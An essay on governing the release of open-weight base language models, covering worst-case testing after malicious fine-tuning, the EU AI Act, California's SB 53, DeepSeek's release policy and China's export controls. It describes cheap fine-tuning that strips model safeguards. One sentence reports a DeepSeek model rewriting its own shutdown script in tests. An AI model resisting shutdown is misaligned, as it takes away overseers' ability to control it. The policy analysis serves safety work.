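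An aligned model's refusal rates don't help estimate the risk of publishing its base, since the base hasn't learned those refusals. Worst-case results, from tests of the aligned model after malicious training, are more useful. The aligned model keeps most of the base's knowledge and adds skill at reasoning and using tools, so a maliciously trained version of it is probably at least as dangerous as anything an attacker could soon make from the base. The main exception is a model whose developer removed dangerous knowledge after pretraining, because the base would still have it.

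The baseline for judging a base model's added risk should also include published aligned models, because attackers can remove their safeguards. For example, Moonshot AI has not published Kimi K3's base model, but releasing it now would probably add little risk, since anyone can already download the finished model and do this. If a company has kept both versions of a model private, publishing the base alone would give attackers most of the model's knowledge, so the base would need to be tested as thoroughly as a finished model.

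Such a test should begin with the developer training the base model into an assistant that doesn't refuse, using the public data and models available to an attacker. The developer would repeat this with budgets from a few hundred dollars to a million or more, then give each assistant a web browser and programming tools and measure how well it carries out long tasks in biology and hacking. Recording the cost and the number of failed attempts would show which attackers could afford to use the base model this way.

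If the developer filtered the pretraining data, the testers should also try training the model on the removed documents. Wallace and colleagues didn't do this, and they list it as a possible limitation of their study. Their results suggest it would have changed little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. But halving a dataset leaves a lot of information in it. This part of the test could matter most for a base model whose developer filtered out a subject thoroughly.

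For a fair comparison, the strongest public model needs the same retraining as the new one. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to retrain every rival model. A public body such as AISI could retrain each leading open model once and share the scores, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat the work and couldn't choose a baseline that favors their own model.

As post-training methods improve, a published base model's absolute risk will rise, but its marginal risk may stay low because the same methods will also improve older public models. A developer using an absolute threshold should therefore publish a base model only if it would still pass after improvements at least as large as the one DeepSeek's October update brought to V4.1 Flash.

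## What rules should govern the release of base weights?

Laws on AI rarely distinguish between a base model and the assistant made from it. Most regulate whoever puts a model on the market or runs a service with it, and developers have to work out from general definitions whether a rule covers a base checkpoint. The table shows how the main rules stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a published base model? |
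|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, but only the largest models have safety duties |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Yes, on the same terms, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Yes, above a very high computing threshold |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI services | In force | Only once somebody offers the public a service built on it |
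| China's export controls on AI technology | Draft, but exporters must already register | Probably, if it contains listed technology, but open release gets an automatic licence |
| DeepSeek's release policy | Company policy, status unclear | Presumably, since it covers all open-weight releases |

The table omits US federal law because *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable federal rule on open weights in July 2025. President Biden's 2023 order had set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the Trump administration had moved towards safety testing in recent months, but he still called for a mandatory rule.

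### Testing the base as a release of its own

The EU AI Act has the strictest testing duty of these laws. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Smaller open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not, even if they are open.

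Pretraining usually uses most of the computing power, so a large model tends to cross this threshold while it is still a base model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything the developer does after the main pretraining run starts as part of the life of one model. The Act therefore covers the base model, but as an early stage of the same model, so a developer that publishes both versions could plausibly argue that one assessment is enough.

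The Code of Practice is more specific. The European Commission (2025) describes its safety chapter as setting out state-of-the-art practices for the most advanced models. Companies that sign agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. They also agree to test the model as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. Read strictly, this means that before a company publishes a base model, it should train a copy into an assistant that doesn't refuse and test that copy, since an attacker would do the same training.

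Many base models fall below the threshold. Training the largest Llama 2 took about 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations, by the rule of thumb used earlier. That is about a twelfth of the threshold, and it is reasonable for a model so far behind today's best to fall below it. The threshold is less suitable for specialised models. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,800 of the threshold, and probably isn't a general-purpose model. This part of the Act would let a developer publish a protein model trained on dangerous viruses without any safety test.

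California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law lets them choose the tests, so a company could comply without testing the base model separately.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is more demanding in one respect. Liu (刘) reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without the safety filters on its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

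However, switching off the filters leaves the refusals in the weights, and an attacker can remove those too. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) summarises the 12-page policy and mentions neither a test after harmful fine-tuning nor a separate rule for base checkpoints, although DeepSeek published the base versions of V4. A test without filters would do little for a base model, which has no filters. Because a base model only continues text and answers questions clumsily, testers would probably underestimate what someone could make from it.

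Amodei wants compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He doesn't mention base models, so a law based on his statement would need to specify which version of a model to test.

A worst-case test of the aligned model usually covers the base model too, so the law could require a separate test of the base model only when the developer publishes it alone or has removed dangerous knowledge after pretraining.

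### Who can stop a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

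These powers suit hosted models better than published weights. The Act doesn't require developers to wait for approval. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which could give the Commission months of warning during a long pretraining run. But companies that sign the Code can wait until release to submit their risk report, which leaves the Commission little chance to object first. If the Commission then orders a developer to withdraw a base model, the developer can remove the download, but everyone who already has a copy keeps it.

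The Code also lets each company decide how much risk is too much. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for the safety framework that companies must write. Under this template, a company compares its test results with its own risk tiers and checks whether its safeguards are good enough before continuing. The Commission can challenge the result, but there is no common level of ability at which a company must keep its weights private.

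In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, assess it regularly, and be ready to impose restrictions if the evidence justified them. This was a sensible response to the models of 2024, but it depended on the government building the capacity to notice when restrictions had become necessary.

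Under DeepSeek's policy, an internal committee decides whether to release a model. DeepSeek approves online service and open weights separately, so a model may be approved for only one of them. Models as strong as the best open ones in a risk area need the red-line analysis and committee approval described earlier, and models as strong as the best closed ones also need the documented safety margin. DeepSeek must also apply its safety measures strictly, preferring those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages.

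The preference for lasting safety measures is a reason to favour protections in the base model, such as data filtering, over refusals added later. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's measures include checking and filtering the pretraining data, but does not say how much data the company removes or on which subjects.

According to Cheng, DeepSeek also records each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. This partly addresses the objection that many small releases could add up to a large danger, but how well depends on the weight the committee gives the cumulative figure.

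The policy's main weakness is that outsiders can't check the margin. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that the company relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The committee has at least seven members, who according to Liu come from management and from teams including safety, legal, models and products. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them, which is better than letting one team do both, but the company still judges its own products. The document is no longer on DeepSeek's website, so outsiders can't be sure that it still applies.

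Amodei's statement doesn't specify who would judge the compulsory tests or what result would block a release. The July open letter argued that broad access helps defenders, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release, rather than leaving the decision to developers' general beliefs about openness.

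Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from a law that kept strong open rivals off the market. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. The same test could also be harder for an open model to pass, because testers should assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, while a company can keep filters on a hosted model. But that difficulty reflects the fact that developers have less control over an open model after release, and a base model has even fewer safeguards than an aligned one.

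*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer gives wider access only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. This could work well for base models if each version of a model had its own tier. For example, a developer might publish a version without virology knowledge and offer the complete version only through its own servers. Amodei mentions research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, and it could also make it practical to divide a model this way.

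Whoever decides whether to release base weights has to decide before publication, because a mistaken release is permanent. One option is for the developer to notify a regulator a fixed time before publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. The regulator could then delay the release if the tests were inadequate. This would delay the developer by only a few weeks.

### Who is responsible for a modified version

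Suppose a company publishes a base model, a stranger trains it into an assistant that helps with anything, and a website hosts the result. Under the EU rules, the stranger usually has none of a model provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

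Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about 11 million dollars at the rental prices used earlier. The computing for the attacks on filtered models cost less than 100 dollars.

The compute threshold has a reasonable purpose, which is to spare the thousands of people who fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, such as adding a language, from the paperwork of a large AI company. Few of them could do it. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model has become. The rule might impose provider duties on someone who spends millions teaching a model Thai, yet it imposes none on someone who removes every refusal in an afternoon.

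In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it caused critical harm. The governor vetoed it. The original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuned copies unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning. Open-model developers objected that they can't control what strangers do with a download. That objection is fair for unusual misuse, but it is weaker when anyone can easily undo the safety training, because the developer can predict that somebody will.

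Licences do little to shift responsibility to users. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it. DeepSeek's position is unclear. Cheng reports that its licence and terms of use cover the harms named in the policy, but DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which in its standard form forbids no particular use.

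Websites that host models have few specific duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site that stores it, as the provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act, but an assistant that never refuses isn't generally illegal in itself. Sites therefore make most decisions under their own policies. Hugging Face has hosted thousands of models with labels such as "uncensored" but removed one marketed for cyberattacks, which suggests it pays more attention to a model's advertised purpose than to whether the model refuses requests.

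A rule against hosting models with their safeguards removed wouldn't cover base models or assistants made directly from them, because these never had safeguards to remove. A host would need to assess what a model can do and whether it will help with serious harm, regardless of how it was made. The host could run standard tests on popular uploads and check obscure ones only if somebody complained.

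Removing a model is also only partly effective, though it does hinder casual users. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce sexual images of children. The original was eventually taken down, but copies kept circulating.

A fair rule would hold each party responsible for what it can foresee and control. The developer would be responsible for dangerous abilities that a proper worst-case test would have found before release. The modifier would be responsible for deliberately making and distributing a harmful version, however little computing it took. The host would have to respond once it knew about a dangerous model. None of the rules in the table divides responsibility this way.

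### What one country's rule can achieve

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes the ban and points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would take a cheap tool away from law-abiding companies and leave the weights available to everyone else. The ban could also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to analyse July's attack.

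Amodei would rather restrict sales of powerful chips to China and stop large-scale distillation of American models. His main aim is to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, and he thinks whether they publish their models is irrelevant to that aim. Chip controls might delay the next powerful Chinese base model, and therefore its misuse, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

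A government can do more about developers in its own territory. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials didn't consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad. Phoenix AI Research Institute (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) cites research by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the previous year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones.

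On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models and agents. The draft leaves out technology already public through open release or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad.

Under the draft, a company that makes AI technology open source would automatically get a licence almost as soon as it applied, according to a ministry interview published by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026). Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but offering it online from China would not. So a company could face more checks for installing a base model privately for one foreign customer than for publishing the weights for everyone. These rules make sense for encouraging openness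 and keeping track of commercial deals, but not for protecting against misuse.

The draft is also unclear about the most dangerous models. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, but a strong general-purpose base model may be able to write such code without special technology. The interview doesn't explain whether a model with that ability would lose its automatic licence. So far the proposal hasn't stopped major releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October, and Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later.

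The United States announced a similar exception in January 2025, when the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but not on published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Under such a rule, a company would need permission to send a secret base model to a foreign partner but could publish the same file online without it.

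The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a Chinese or American developer of a large base model has the same duties as a French one. The threat of a fine should influence companies that want European customers. It matters less to a developer with no business in Europe, and people in Europe could still download that developer's model from a site elsewhere.

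Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Webster also expects Chinese officials to restrict releases if they decide the risks outweigh the economic benefits. He doubts that fear of domestic dissent will lead them to do so, since the government already monitors the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen seems more likely to change their minds.

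Webster notes that, instead of responding with a ban, Chinese officials could require developers to keep key information out of the training data, which would protect the base model as well as the assistant. He adds that officials may feel they have time, because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months and American companies will probably run into new dangers first. In November 2026, China's planning agency announced that it was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model, according to Phoenix AI Research Institute. If those standards covered pretraining data, they could affect base models far more than the export controls.

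Without such cooperation, a national rule would mainly delay public access to the most capable base models. If the United States kept its best base models private and Chinese companies continued to publish theirs, the delay would last only the few months by which open models trail closed ones. That could be long enough to repair important software, if someone uses the time for that.
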